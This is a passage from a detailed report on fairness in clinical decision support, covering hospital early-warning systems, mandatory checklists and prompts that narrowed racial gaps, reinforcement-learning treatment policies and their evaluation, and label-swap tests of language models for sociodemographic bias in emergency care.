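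Steroid prescribing may be another mismatch. It rose among men, and among patients from areas with more resources or fewer racialised residents and newcomers, although the predictions were about equally accurate for women and for patients from other areas. This is weaker evidence, because a rise that is significant in one group and not in another doesn't prove that the groups differ. For example, if prescribing rose by 4 percentage points in men, with a margin of error of 3, and by 3 points in women, with a margin of error of 4, only the men's rise would be significant, even though the two rises differed by just one point.

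Deaths in hospital, excluding palliative patients, fell from 2.1% to 1.6%. No single group had a statistically significant change in these deaths after the researchers adjusted for multiple comparisons. No group had a significant change in deaths from all causes or in transfers to intensive care either.

This is very weak evidence about whether the groups benefited equally. With 1,000 patients in a group in each period, a fall in the death rate from 2.1% to 1.6% means 16 deaths instead of 21, a difference that could easily be due to chance. A study would need about 11,000 patients per group in each period to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall of that size. The main study of CHARTwatch had 13,649 general medicine admissions in all, according to *Machine Learning in Causal Effect Estimation and Causal Evaluation of ML‐Enabled Interventions*, a review of such studies.

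Because palliative patients are left out, an alert may also lower the mortality figure without saving a life, if it leads staff to move a dying patient to palliative care. This matters most for homeless patients, because the alerts seem to have led to more discussions about the limits of their treatment.

### What the two designs can establish

The two studies have almost opposite gaps in their data.

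| | New York alerts | CHARTwatch |
|---|---|---|
| Did the study know who needed an alert? | No | Yes, from later deaths and transfers to intensive care |
| Did it record clinicians' responses? | Yes | No |
| Did it record the care patients received? | Only actions taken through the alert | Yes |
| Did it record deaths? | No | Yes |
| Did it record patients' race? | Yes | No, only the make-up of their neighbourhood |
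| What did it compare? | Patient groups using the same system | Patients before and after the launch |

The New York study is good at showing whether clinicians respond differently to the same alert for different patients. It covered so many alerts that it would probably have found any large racial gap. But it adjusts only for what the records contain. Viswanadham and colleagues write that Black patients with high blood pressure are more likely to have it poorly controlled. If so, an equal response rate to their blood pressure alerts would be too low. The study also can't show what the alerts achieved, because it included no patients treated without them.

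CHARTwatch's evaluation includes a comparison group treated without alerts, but those patients were admitted before the system launched. The launch came during the Covid pandemic, so other changes on the wards at the time could also have affected care. The researchers excluded patients admitted with Covid or flu, which addresses only the pandemic's most direct effect. The main study also followed 8,470 admissions to specialist wards that didn't have the alerts. If deaths had fallen just as much there, CHARTwatch would be an unlikely explanation for the fall.

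A before-and-after comparison is somewhat better at comparing groups than at measuring a tool's overall effect. If a staff shortage affects men and women equally, it cancels out when a researcher compares the change in men's care with the change in women's. Equal effects are harder to assume for homeless patients. The pandemic disrupted shelters as well as hospitals, so the homeless patients admitted in 2021 may have differed from those admitted earlier in ways that weighting can't fix. The rise in code status orders is so large that these differences probably don't explain all of it. The study also has no data on how staff used the alerts, so it can't show whether they responded differently for homeless patients.

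A randomised trial deals with most of these problems. CONCERN, another early-warning system, looks for signs of worry in how nurses document their patients. Researchers tested it at four American hospitals, randomising clusters of patients to the system or to usual care. *Evaluating Equity in Usage and Effectiveness of the CONCERN Early Warning System* (2025) used the trial's data to examine how clinicians used the tool and how many patients died.

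Clinicians opened the screen explaining a patient's score about equally often regardless of the patient's sex, race, ethnicity or language. Opening the screen is a limited measure of response, since a doctor can open it and do nothing, or act on the score without opening it. The system reduced the risk of dying in hospital by 36% overall, with similar results in most groups and a larger reduction, 58%, among patients whose main language wasn't English.

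The difference between the language groups is unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.0082), even though the researchers also compared patients by sex, race and ethnicity. Patients who struggle to describe their symptoms in English may benefit more from a system that picks up on nurses' concerns. More frequent use doesn't explain the difference, because clinicians opened the screen no more often for these patients than for others.

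## Prompts that narrowed racial gaps in care

Some decision-support tools check each patient against a fixed list of criteria, without making a prediction, and recommend the same action for everyone who meets them. Researchers introduced such prompts at two American hospitals and in a group of six children's emergency departments, and each time a racial gap in care shrank for at least some patients. Before the prompts, white patients had been getting less of the care in two of the three cases.

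### Blood clots at Johns Hopkins

Hospital patients can develop blood clots in their legs, which can travel to the lungs and kill them. Many patients should get a blood-thinning drug to prevent this, but others have a low risk of clots or a high risk of bleeding. A 2005 audit of surgical patients at Johns Hopkins Hospital in Baltimore found that only 33% had a prescription that matched the guidelines, according to *The Johns Hopkins Venous Thromboembolism Collaborative* (2016), a review by the team that tried to fix the problem.

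In *Eliminating healthcare disparities via mandatory clinical decision support*, Lau, Haider and colleagues (2015) studied a mandatory checklist that their team built into the computer system doctors use to admit patients. The doctor ticks the patient's risk factors and any reasons to avoid blood thinners, and the tool recommends a treatment. The study compared prescriptions before and after the checklist was introduced, for 1,599 trauma patients and 1,942 medical patients. Appold (2017), in *Top ways to curtail gender bias in healthcare*, gives the figures for men and women. The table shows the share of patients with the right prescription.

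| Patients | Before | After | Gap before | Gap after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trauma, Black and white | 70.1% and 56.6% | 84.5% and 85.5% | 13.5 points | 1.0 point, reversed |
| Medical, Black and white | 69.5% and 61.7% | 91.8% and 88.0% | 7.8 points | 3.8 points |
| Trauma, men and women | 69% and 55% | 85% and 82% | 14 points | 3 points |

Before the tool was introduced, Black patients in the study got better care than white patients. Elliott Haut, a surgeon on the team, told Appold that they couldn't explain this gap or the one between men and women.

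The result for trauma patients is impressive, but "eliminated" is too strong for the medical patients. Lau and colleagues use the word because the remaining gap wasn't statistically significant (P = 0.082). That P-value implies a 95% confidence interval from roughly zero to 8 points, so the gap might not have shrunk at all. The ratio of missed care also rose. White medical patients were 1.26 times as likely as Black patients to go without the right prescription before the tool, and 1.46 times as likely afterwards. When care improves for everyone, this ratio can grow even as the gap in percentage points shrinks.

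The team also measured health outcomes, though the 2015 study compared only prescriptions by race and sex. The team counted a clot as preventable only if the patient had lacked the right prescription. Preventable clots fell from 1.0% to 0.17% of trauma patients and from 1.1% to zero among medical patients. Major bleeding and deaths did not change significantly among the medical patients. The share of trauma patients without the right prescription fell from 33.8% to 15.6%, so their rate of preventable clots would have fallen to about 0.46% even if the drugs did nothing. The fall in all clots among trauma patients was not statistically significant.

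### Aspirin in pregnancy at Cedars-Sinai

Low-dose aspirin can help prevent pre-eclampsia, a dangerous form of high blood pressure in pregnancy, but doctors often fail to recommend it to women at risk. Cedars-Sinai Medical Center in Los Angeles added a prompt to its electronic records. Wong, Johnson and colleagues (2025) read the charts of 677 patients from the winter of 2019–20 and 649 from the winter of 2023–24 for *Elimination of a Threefold Racial Disparity in Aspirin Recommendation*. They counted aspirin as recommended if the doctor had ordered it or recorded a discussion about it.

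Among patients who met the criteria, the share with a recommendation rose from 23.5% to 78.1% after the prompt. Before the prompt, it was 10.4% for Black patients and 26.5% for other patients, a ratio of about 2.5. Afterwards, it was 82.1% for Black patients and 77.6% for others. The improvement for Black patients is far too large to be due to chance, but the estimated difference between the groups after the prompt is imprecise. Its P-value of 0.54 implies a confidence interval from about 10 points lower for Black patients to 19 points higher.

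Wong and colleagues found no difference in high blood pressure disorders or in other outcomes for mothers and babies. The study was too small to detect a realistic benefit, so this is not good evidence that the extra aspirin was useless. About 270 patients met the criteria in the second period. If 10% of them would develop pre-eclampsia without aspirin and the drug prevents a quarter of cases, recommending it to an extra 55% of these patients would prevent about four cases, even if everyone took it.

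The prompt appeared for only 109 of the eligible patients, or 40%. Even if all 109 got a recommendation, at least 63% of the other eligible patients must have got one without a prompt. Some of them were already taking aspirin, which stopped the prompt from appearing. Wong and colleagues also suggest that doctors learned from the prompt to recommend aspirin on their own. That is plausible, but anything else that changed doctors' habits over those four years would produce the same pattern.

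### Testing teenagers for chlamydia and gonorrhoea

Pickett, Cafferty and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigation of Racial and Ethnic Differences in Chlamydia and Gonorrhea Testing*, compared two kinds of prompt at six children's emergency departments. The study covered 94,743 visits by patients aged 15 to 21 between January 2021 and September 2022. After a baseline phase without prompts, nurses offered patients a tablet with questions about their sexual health.

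In the targeted phase, the tool calculated each patient's risk from their answers. If the patient was sexually active or had symptoms, an alert showed the clinician the risk category, with instructions to discuss testing and order it if the patient agreed. In the universal phase, the tablet explained why testing mattered and asked patients whether they wanted it. If they said yes, an alert notified the clinician of the request without mentioning risk.

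| | Baseline | Targeted | Universal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visits | 18,256 | 40,185 | 36,302 |
| Visits with an alert | None | 1,479 (3.7%) | 531 (1.7%) |
| Black patients tested after an alert | – | 56% | 71% |
| White patients tested after an alert | – | 50% | 70% |
| All patients tested, with or without an alert | 7.7% | 7.4% | 7.4% |

The alert figures for the universal phase leave out one hospital with missing data.

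At baseline, the odds of testing were 2.10 times as high for Black patients as for white patients of the same age and gender at the same hospital. In the targeted phase the ratio was 2.09, so the alerts made no difference to the gap. In the universal phase, clinicians tested patients of all races at similar rates when an alert appeared. This result includes only 81 white patients, so the margin of error on the difference between Black and white patients is about 11 percentage points.

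The effects most likely differed because targeted alerts left the clinician more to do. A targeted alert required a private conversation about sex, sometimes with a parent nearby, which the clinician could decide wasn't worth having. A universal alert appeared after the patient had asked for the test, so the clinician only had to order it.

The study doesn't establish that targeting by risk is worse than offering everyone a test, because the risk rule was broad, covering any sexually active patient, and the two phases also differed in who asked for the patient's consent. Pickett and colleagues acknowledge that the targeted alerts might have narrowed the gap if the tablet had asked at-risk patients whether they wanted a test.

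Targeting can also preserve a gap for a good reason, if more patients in one group meet a sound risk rule. An offer to everyone replaces that rule with the patient's own choice, which can also differ between groups. In the universal phase, 2.6% of Black patients and 0.8% of white patients triggered an alert, partly because nurses had offered the tablet to a larger share of Black patients. The alerts led to tests for 1.9% of all Black patients and 0.5% of all white patients.

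The racial gap closed only in how clinicians responded to requests. Only 360 of the phase's 2,685 tests followed a recorded alert, and the earlier differences remained among patients without an alert. Nurses offered the tablet at about one in six visits across the two phases. Hospitals that already used tablets to screen for suicide risk were far more likely to offer it, which suggests that prompts work better as part of an existing routine.

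The original gap could have harmed either group. American guidelines recommend yearly testing for all sexually active women under 25, so clinicians may have been missing infections in white patients. But extra testing can also harm the group that gets it. Suppose 10% of patients in each of two groups are infected, and clinicians test 20% of one group and 10% of the other at random. They will record infections in 2% of the first group and 1% of the second, so the first group will appear to have twice the risk. Clinicians who believe those figures may then test that group even more. Pickett and colleagues describe this cycle, but they didn't analyse test results, so their study can't show whether clinicians tested Black patients too much or white patients too little. The study also didn't measure health outcomes.

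### Why a fixed rule can narrow a gap

Without a prompt, a clinician has to remember that a treatment exists, notice that the patient might qualify and decide to offer it. A fixed rule takes over the first two steps, so they no longer depend on the clinician's memory or impression of the patient. For eligible patients,

P(treated) = P(considered) × P(treated | considered).

Suppose doctors consider blood thinners for 80% of eligible patients in Group A and 60% in Group B, and prescribe them to 90% of the patients they consider. Then 72% of Group A and 54% of Group B get the drug. A mandatory checklist that makes doctors consider every eligible patient raises both rates to 90% and closes the 18-point gap. It works without data on patients' race or an explanation of why doctors overlooked Group B.

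If doctors also prescribe at different rates to the patients they consider in each group, the checklist closes only part of the gap. With prescribing rates of 90% in Group A and 80% in Group B, the gap would narrow from 24 points to 10. This fits the testing study, where the targeted alerts left clinicians to decide whether to start a conversation.

### Other changes at the same time

The Johns Hopkins and Cedars-Sinai studies compared patients treated before and after a tool was introduced, so something other than the tool could have caused some of the effects attributed to it. At Johns Hopkins, correct prescribing on the surgical services had already risen from 33% to 62% with paper forms and staff meetings before the computer tool was introduced.

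Comparing groups within the same hospital protects less against the effects of other improvements in care here than it did for CHARTwatch, the early-warning system in Toronto. A general improvement cancels out only if it raises both groups' rates by the same number of points. A group at 70% has less room to improve than a group at 55%, so a prompt, better training or pressure from managers will all tend to narrow the gap if they move both groups towards 100%.

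Bahl, Moote and colleagues (2024) used a stronger design in *Impact of Clinical Decision Support*. They studied University of Michigan Health, which alternated between voluntary and mandatory clot-risk assessments in four stages from 2008 to 2016. Alternating makes it easier to separate a tool's effect from that of other improvements, which are unlikely to come and go on the same schedule.

*The Role of Decision Support Systems in Attenuating Racial Biases* examines gaps between Black and white patients with diabetes in amputations and operations to restore blood flow. It uses a difference-in-differences design, which compares the change where a tool is introduced with the change over the same period where it isn't. George Mason University (2020) summarises the finding as evidence that decision support can reduce racial disparities in hospital decisions.

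*Differences in Use of Clinical Decision Support Tools* (Roberts, Marino and colleagues, 2023) examined heart-disease prevention in 576 primary care practices. In practices that used decision support, differences by race and sex were small and not statistically significant. This is weaker evidence because the study compared practices at a single point in time, and practices that invest in these tools may be better run in other ways.

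### What clinicians and patients still decide

A mandatory checklist forces doctors to assess the patient, but they can ignore the recommendation. In *Inaccuracies of Venous Thromboembolism Risk Assessment and Prevention Practices*, Lau, Bhave and colleagues (2025) studied 4,021 medical patients admitted to Johns Hopkins in early 2019, when the hospital used a newer version of the checklist. Only 47.1% got the treatment that matched their doctor's risk assessment. Many of the rest were low-risk patients who got blood thinners they didn't need.

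Gaps between patient groups can reopen when doctors depart from a tool's advice. In *Use of a Risk Assessment Model for Venous Thromboembolism*, doctors ordered preventive treatment for 37,573 of the 102,875 patients a risk model had classed as low risk. Calculated from the paper's figures, the treatment rates were 38% for men and 35% for women, and 35% for white patients and 40% for everyone else. Some of these decisions were probably sensible, since the treated patients were older and less mobile.

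An earlier review of more than 100,000 prescribed doses at Johns Hopkins found that patients did not receive 12% of them, mostly because they or their families declined. Some nurses had presented the injections as optional. In response, the hospital added another prompt that paged a nurse educator when a patient missed a dose. The educator could then visit and explain why the drug mattered.

*Using electronic health record system triggers to target delivery* (Owodunni, Haut and colleagues, 2020) compared four wards that had this service with 12 that didn't, over 19,652 visits. On the four wards, missed doses fell from 7.4% to 4.9% for Black patients and from 10.6% to 6.2% for white patients. They changed little on the other 12. The educator reached only 37.5% of eligible patients. White patients had again been getting less of the treatment, this time because they missed more of the doses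 their doctors had prescribed.

### When the rule or its inputs are wrong

A fixed rule prevents mistakes that individual doctors would make, but an error in the rule is repeated wherever the rule is used. For example, the old equation for estimating kidney function delayed transplants for Black patients across the country.

A sound rule can also give bad advice if doctors enter the wrong facts. In the 2019 records from Johns Hopkins, a blood specialist who redid the assessments disagreed with the admitting doctor about the risk level of 34.7% of patients. Most of these were high-risk patients whom the doctor had classed as low risk, including 21 of the 36 patients who developed a clot in hospital. The doctors' scores predicted clots hardly better than chance, with an AUC of 0.52, compared with 0.74 for the specialist's.

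The specialist and the admitting doctor disagreed most about reduced mobility, which was enough on its own to classify a patient as high risk. The comparison was unfair to the admitting doctor, who had to guess how far each patient would move, while the specialist could see what nurses had since recorded. Lau and colleagues therefore recommend filling in known facts automatically and reassessing patients during their stay.

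Checklists that depend on judgement can introduce bias. If doctors underestimated immobility more often in women, the tool would recommend too little treatment for them, and an audit based on the recorded risk scores would miss the problem.

The criteria themselves may suit some groups better than others. Quigley, Sun and colleagues (2025) report in *Miscalibration of venous thromboembolic risk assessment models across race and ethnicity* that models for predicting clots in medical patients are miscalibrated by race and ethnicity. A hospital that made such a model mandatory would undertreat any group whose risk the model underestimates.

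Obra, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *Potential for Algorithmic Bias in Clinical Decision Instrument Development*, reviewed 690 scores and rules on MDCalc, a popular website for doctors. In the studies behind these tools, 73% of participants were white and 55% were men. For 26% of the tools, the outcome depended on following patients up after their first visit, which is harder when patients lack a reliable phone or transport. These findings are warning signs, but they don't prove that the tools work badly for any group. A hospital should still check a tool on its own patients before making it mandatory, because fewer doctors will then be able to catch its mistakes.

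## Treatment policies learned from past care

The checklists at Johns Hopkins applied rules written by experts, while some newer tools learn their rules from records of past treatments and their results. These tools use reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning that searches for the choices with the best results over time, and they recommend a treatment without first showing a risk score. In *The Evidence Ladder for Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare*, Zhao (2026) finds that the field has produced many of these treatment policies but little evidence of how they affect patients. There is even less evidence on fairness, and most of it consists of estimates from old data.

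### A weekly choice about opioid counselling

PowerED is one of the few systems of this kind that has treated patients. Piette, Thomas and colleagues (2023), in *An Automatically Adaptive Digital Health Intervention to Decrease Opioid-Related Risk*, describe its use with 228 people who had visited one of two Michigan emergency departments in pain and had recently misused opioid painkillers. Every week for 12 weeks, the system chose what kind of phone call each patient would get. Its parts illustrate the four basic terms of reinforcement learning:

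- The **state** is what the system knows about the patient when it chooses, such as recent pain scores, opioid misuse at enrolment and the number of sessions so far.
- The **action** is the choice itself: an automated call of under 5 minutes, an automated call of 5 to 10 minutes, or a 20-minute call from a counsellor.
- The **reward** is the result the system tries to improve, here a weekly score based on the patient's own reports of opioid misuse.
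- The **policy** is the rule that turns a state into an action.

PowerED started by choosing among the three types of call at random and shifted towards whichever seemed to work best. Counsellors' share of the calls fell from 33.5% in the first five weeks to 16.4% after 125 weeks, while patients' reported risk improved. Because counsellor time was scarce, a patient group could lose out if PowerED recommended counsellor calls for it less often.

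### Estimating a new policy's results from old records

PowerED learned while it was treating patients. That would be too dangerous for most treatments, so researchers usually train a policy on existing records and then estimate how well it would have done. This is called off-policy evaluation. For a single decision, the simplest estimate, set out in *FairITR*, is the average over all patients of

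(1 if the patient's actual treatment matches the new policy, otherwise 0) × outcome / probability of that treatment.

Suppose doctors gave a treatment to 20 of 100 similar patients and 15 of the 20 recovered. An analyst can estimate how many would have recovered if all 100 had been treated by counting each treated patient five times, which gives 75 recoveries. The estimate is valid only if the records contain every factor that influenced both the doctors' choices and the patients' recovery, and every type of patient had some chance of getting each treatment.

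Finding patients whose past care matches a new policy gets much harder when decisions repeat. If an old system chose among three options at random each week for 12 weeks, only one patient in 531,441 would match the new policy every week. Researchers therefore often use fitted Q evaluation, which trains a model to predict future rewards from each state and action. The model produces an estimate even for combinations of state and action that rarely appear in the records.

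Evaluating a treatment policy on records of past care can show an improvement that doesn't exist. Suppose two drugs work equally well, but doctors give drug A to patients with mild illness, 80% of whom recover, and drug B to patients with severe illness, 40% of whom recover. If half of the patients have mild illness, 60% recover overall. An evaluation that ignores severity would predict that giving everyone drug A raises recovery to 80%, when it would stay at 60%. If most of the severely ill patients came from poor areas, the new policy would also deny those patients drug B, even though switching wouldn't help them.

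*Confounding Masquerading as Improvement* (Rhee, 2026) found a subtler version of this problem in the records of 44,894 stroke patients at 20 South Korean hospitals. Rhee trained policies to choose among six combinations of blood-thinning drugs and statins, and used fitted Q evaluation to compare them with doctors' decisions. The reward depended mainly on how disabled patients were three months later, which depends heavily on how severe the stroke was. Rhee therefore repeated the comparison with a reward that counted only the difference between a patient's actual result and the result expected from facts known before treatment.

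| Reward | Estimated gain over doctors | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Disability after three months | 0.0069 | 0.048 |
| The same, with a penalty for getting worse early on | 0.0101 | 0.0002 |
| Disability compared with the expected level | 0.0033 | 0.13 |
| Disability and early worsening, both compared with the expected level | 0.0025 | 0.29 |

The most impressive result (p = 0.0002) also passed a standard check for unrecorded differences between patients. The check did not detect the problem because severity was recorded and affected the result through the reward. The gain was tiny to begin with, in units where one point on the six-point disability scale equals 0.167. Rhee's correction may have removed up to about 27% of any real benefit, but even with that added back, the gain would be less than 3% of a point.

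Correcting the reward also removed an apparent difference between hospitals. The policy had seemed to offer more at hospitals whose doctors disagreed with it more often, but the correction weakened the correlation from −0.50 to about zero. A difference between racial groups could be illusory too, so an auditor should check whether it remains after this kind of correction before trying to explain it.

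### How past inequality enters a policy

Unequal care in the past can affect what a policy learns about a treatment. If a clinic offered counselling to one group only after a crisis, that group's results would look poor, and a policy learned from those records could rate counselling as ineffective for them. Zhao warns that this can reinforce itself, because giving a group fewer resources can reduce the benefit recorded later, which then seems to justify giving the group even less.

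Differences in what patients report can also lead to unequal care. In *Counterfactually Fair Reinforcement Learning via Sequential Data Preprocessing*, Wang, Shi and colleagues (2025) cite research showing that Hispanic Americans often report fewer pain conditions despite being more sensitive to pain. A policy that didn't account for this difference might assign them fewer calls from counsellors. This is a plausible risk for PowerED, but nobody has shown that it happened there.

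The reward can be unfair too. PowerED gave its best score when patients reported no misuse, and Piette and colleagues think some patients probably under-reported it. When the system predicted that a counsellor and an automated call would work equally well, it chose the automated call to save money and time. If patients in one group always reported no misuse, whatever they had done, all three types of call would seem to work perfectly for them, and the system would stop assigning them calls from counsellors.

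### The least evidence about the patients who got the least care

Suppose a clinic has records of 1,000 patients in each of two groups, and it gave counselling to 30% of Group A but 3% of Group B. A researcher who wants to estimate the results of counselling everyone can use 300 counselled patients from Group A and 30 from Group B. If about half of them did well, the margin of error is 6 percentage points for Group A and 18 for Group B. The 30 patients may also differ from the rest of Group B, since someone made an exception for them.

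An audit is therefore least reliable for the group most likely to have been treated unfairly. Large datasets don't necessarily help. In the stroke registry, only about 760 patients (1.7%) got a single antiplatelet drug, such as aspirin, without a statin. A subgroup with 5% of the registry's patients might include 38 of them. Rhee found erratic differences in estimated benefit by age and sex, and attributes them to the model extrapolating beyond its data.

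PowerED has the same problem on a smaller scale. Only 10 of its 228 patients were Hispanic. If they were typical of the study's patients, the system assigned them about 24 counsellor calls in total over the study, and they completed about 14. Patients who couldn't communicate in English weren't eligible, so the data contain nothing about how the calls would work for them.

### Who would have got more treatment

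Wang and colleagues used data on 207 PowerED patients to train and compare new policies. One policy used pain scores with a demographic attribute (age, education, sex or ethnicity). It recommended more treatment for younger, more educated, non-Hispanic and male patients. No patient was treated under this policy, and the algorithm in the actual trial didn't use these attributes.

Pain scores can carry information about the attribute even when it is left out, so the researchers tested a correction for "counterfactual fairness". Under this standard, which is close to Bian and colleagues' counterfactual action fairness, a patient should get the recommendation they would have got in the other group.

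Like Bian and colleagues, the researchers estimate the score a patient would have in the other group by adding the average difference between the groups. If Hispanic patients report an average pain score of 5 and non-Hispanic patients report 6, a Hispanic patient who reports 4 gets an estimated score of 5. The policy receives both scores. A non-Hispanic patient who reports 5 gets an estimated score of 4, so the policy receives the same two scores and makes the same recommendation.

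In later weeks, the method also has to allow for what happened before. If s is the patient's actual score, ŝ the estimated score in the other group, and m the average score expected after a given score and treatment, then

ŝ this week = s this week − m(s last week, own group) + m(ŝ last week, other group),

with last week's treatment the same in both terms. The method estimates rewards in the same way and averages them across the groups.

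In the table, "decisions that change" is the estimated share of weekly choices that would differ if the patient belonged to the other group. The reward is the estimated total over time, with later weeks counting for less, out of a maximum of 60.

| Attribute | Decisions that change, attribute used | Attribute left out | Corrected | Reward, attribute used | Reward, corrected | Reward, random choices |
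|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Education | 44% | 10% | 6% | 57.09 | 57.05 | 56.61 |
| Age | 59% | 10% | 8% | 57.29 | 57.11 | 56.66 |
| Sex | 61% | 8% | 7% | 57.20 | 56.95 | 56.53 |
| Ethnicity | 39% | 21% | 16% | 56.87 | 56.93 | 56.54 |

Most of the improvement in fairness came from leaving the attribute out, and the correction added a little. The largest drop in estimated reward was 0.25, for sex, while the reward rose slightly for ethnicity. These differences are no larger than the variation between repeated runs of the same method.

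Fairness worsened results only slightly, but by this measure almost any policy would have done the same. Even choosing calls at random worsened them by only 0.3 to 0.7 points. Patients already had the best possible risk score in 81% of the weeks with data, which left little room for one policy to beat another. The ethnicity results are especially weak because the researchers evaluated the policies on a fifth of the patients, which would include about two Hispanic people.

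Zhang, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *A Distribution Mapping Approach to Counterfactually Fair Reinforcement Learning*, reanalysed the same trial with a more flexible correction. The correction matches ranks instead of adding an average difference, so a patient at the 30th percentile of their own group gets the score at the 30th percentile of the other. Compared with leaving the attribute out, this reduced the share of decisions that change from 17% to 10% for ethnicity and from 17% to 11% for education. For sex, the share rose from 6% to 9%, perhaps because errors in the estimated scores outweighed a small original bias. The team estimated the counterfactual scores for this test with its own method, so the test would miss any mistake in the method's assumptions.

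Like Bian and colleagues' method, both corrections treat every difference between groups as something to remove. If one group really is in less pain, rather than under-reporting it, the corrections give its members treatment that others need more.

Leaving out an attribute can even widen a gap. *FairITR* tested several methods on records of 5,735 critically ill patients, some of whom had a catheter inserted to measure heart function. With one method, removing insurance status widened the gap in recommendations between patients with and without private insurance from 4.6 to 7.2 percentage points. The researchers' own method, which aims for equal recommendation rates, reduced the gap to 1.2 points.

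### Waymark's Medicaid programme

Waymark is an American company that coordinates care for people on Medicaid. Its staff decide whom to contact, whether to phone or visit, and when to involve a clinician. In two 2025 papers, researchers trained policies on records of these decisions. All seven authors list Waymark as an employer or affiliation. Both papers evaluate the policies retrospectively, so neither provides evidence that patients got better care.

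*Hybrid Adaptive Conformal Offline Reinforcement Learning for Fair Population Health Management* (Basu, Patel and colleagues, 2025) used 2.77 million decisions about 168,126 patients. The reward was negative after an emergency visit or hospital admission. This is a closer measure of health than the total cost that Optum's tool predicted, but a patient who needed a hospital and couldn't get to one would still count as a success.

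The method first estimates the risk of an emergency at each decision and sets aside the riskiest decisions. The rate of emergencies was 1.82% across all decisions and 1.15% among the 88% that remained. The rate is lower because some of the emergencies were no longer counted, not because harm was reduced. The risk estimate depends on the patient's situation and not on the action being considered, so it can't show which action is unsafe.

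The companion paper, *Feasibility-Guided Fair Adaptive Offline Reinforcement Learning for Medicaid Population Health Management* (Basu, Patel and colleagues, 2025), sets a separate risk threshold for each group. One version equalises "coverage", the share of a group's decisions that fall below its threshold. The other caps the rate of emergencies among those decisions.

The coverage version kept coverage nearly equal across racial groups, as designed, at between 87.5% and 88.1%. But outreach could still be unequal, because after applying the thresholds, the researchers trained the policy to imitate what staff had done in the remaining cases. If staff had made fewer home visits to one group, the policy could learn the same pattern.

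The cap on emergencies hardly restricted anything. It allowed a rate of about 3.1%, which is 2 percentage points above the 1.1% seen under a single threshold, while the rate with no threshold at all was under 2%. More than 99% of decisions passed. Groups with fewer than 200 records got the general threshold, so the smallest groups would not receive the adjustment.

None of these changes made a clear difference to the estimated results. On a scale where zero means no emergencies, the policy with separate thresholds by age scored −0.157 (95% confidence interval −0.171 to −0.144), and a version that imitated staff with extra weight on under-represented groups scored −0.158. Basu and colleagues say the similarity is partly by design, because they used a simple evaluation model and emergencies were rare. That explanation is fair, but it also means the evaluation could have missed a real benefit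 or harm. The comparison by race included only 99 Asian and 111 Hispanic patient histories.

The first paper also compares the average rewards recorded for different groups: −0.150 for Black patients, −0.177 for white patients and −0.206 for Hispanic patients. These rewards resulted from staff decisions, so they don't show how the new policy would perform. Basu and colleagues sensibly present them as an audit and avoid causal claims, since fewer recorded emergencies could reflect better health or worse access to hospitals.

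### Testing a policy on new patients

Only a prospective study can show whether a learned policy helps each group. Zhao recommends starting with a silent trial, in which the tool makes recommendations that nobody sees. This would reveal gaps in the recommendations without putting patients at risk. The next step for most treatments is to randomise patients to the policy or usual care, separately within each subgroup the researchers plan to compare.

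For low-risk actions such as phone calls, researchers can also re-randomise each patient every week. This micro-randomised design provides many comparisons per patient and ensures that every group receives each option some of the time, which solves the problem of missing data on rarely treated groups. It works best for short-term effects, so researchers may still need a separate trial to measure overdoses or deaths.

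The trial needs an outcome that means the same thing in every group and isn't just the reward used in training. For an opioid programme, that might include overdoses or emergency visits as well as what patients report by phone. Researchers also need to record which action the tool recommended, whether staff overrode it and whether the patient received it. PowerED patients completed only 59% of the counsellor calls they were assigned, so equal recommendations could easily have led to unequal care. If places are limited, both arms should have the same number of counsellors so that the trial doesn't partly measure the effect of extra staff.

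The hardest requirement to meet is sample size. If a policy cut the share of patients with emergency visits from 20% to 15%, a trial would need about 900 patients per arm in a subgroup to have an 80% chance of detecting the reduction there. Detecting with the same probability that one subgroup gets the whole benefit and another gets none would take about 1,900 patients per arm in each subgroup, or 7,600 in total. If Hispanic patients made up the same share of participants as in PowerED, a trial would have to recruit about 41,000 people to include 1,800 of them, so a realistic trial would have to recruit deliberately from the groups being studied.

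## Language models given the same patient under different labels

A large language model, such as GPT-4o, answers questions in ordinary text, so researchers can run a label-swap test by changing the word for the patient's group and asking again. This doesn't require enrolling any patients, while comparing subgroups in a trial can take thousands. Some of the cases come from real records, but no clinician acted on the answers, so these experiments can't establish whether doctors would follow the advice or whether it would harm anyone.

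### A thousand emergency cases in 32 versions

Most later tests build on a study that Mahmud Omar and colleagues published in *Nature Medicine* in April 2025. They gave nine language models 1,000 emergency department cases, each in 32 versions, and collected more than 1.7 million answers, according to Mount Sinai's *Is AI in Medicine Playing Fair?* Half of the cases came from real patients and half were synthetic. One version of each case was a control with no social or demographic label, and each of the other 31 had a different label, according to TechTarget's *Understanding GenAI's sociodemographic bias in healthcare*.

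The models answered four kinds of question. An earlier version of the study, by Omar, Soffer and colleagues (2024), in *Socio-Demographic Biases in Medical Decision-Making by Large Language Models*, gives the options:

- **Triage:** urgent or non-urgent.
- **Tests:** none, basic tests such as blood tests, basic imaging such as an X-ray, or advanced imaging such as a CT or MRI scan.
- **Treatment:** outpatient care, observation, admission to a ward or admission to intensive care.
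- **Mental health:** whether the patient needs an assessment.

The team ran that earlier version in September 2024 on GPT-4o and on open models from the Llama, Qwen, Gemma and Phi families.

The published study compared the answers with a baseline from doctors and with each model's own answers for the control version. Healthcare Innovation's *LLMs Demonstrate Biases in Mount Sinai Research Study* (2025) reports that models more often recommended urgent care, invasive procedures or mental health assessments for patients labelled Black, homeless or LGBTQIA+. The models recommended significantly more CT and MRI scans for patients labelled high-income, and often recommended only basic tests or none for those labelled low- or middle-income. These differences remained after the researchers corrected for the large number of comparisons, and clinical guidelines didn't support differences that large.

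For some LGBTQIA+ groups, the models recommended mental health assessments about six to seven times as often as clinically indicated. The label may not account for all of the excess. Suppose doctors think that 5% of patients need an assessment, and a model recommends one for 20% of patients without a label and 32% of those labelled transgender. The second rate is more than six times the doctors' rate. Removing the label would eliminate the unfair difference between the groups, but the model would still recommend assessments four times as often as doctors would.

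Omar and colleagues describe their results as a snapshot of how models behaved at the time. Other researchers have since run the same benchmark on OpenEvidence, a tool many American doctors use (*Asymmetric sociodemographic disparity in evidence-grounded clinical AI*).

### Stomach complaints and dizziness

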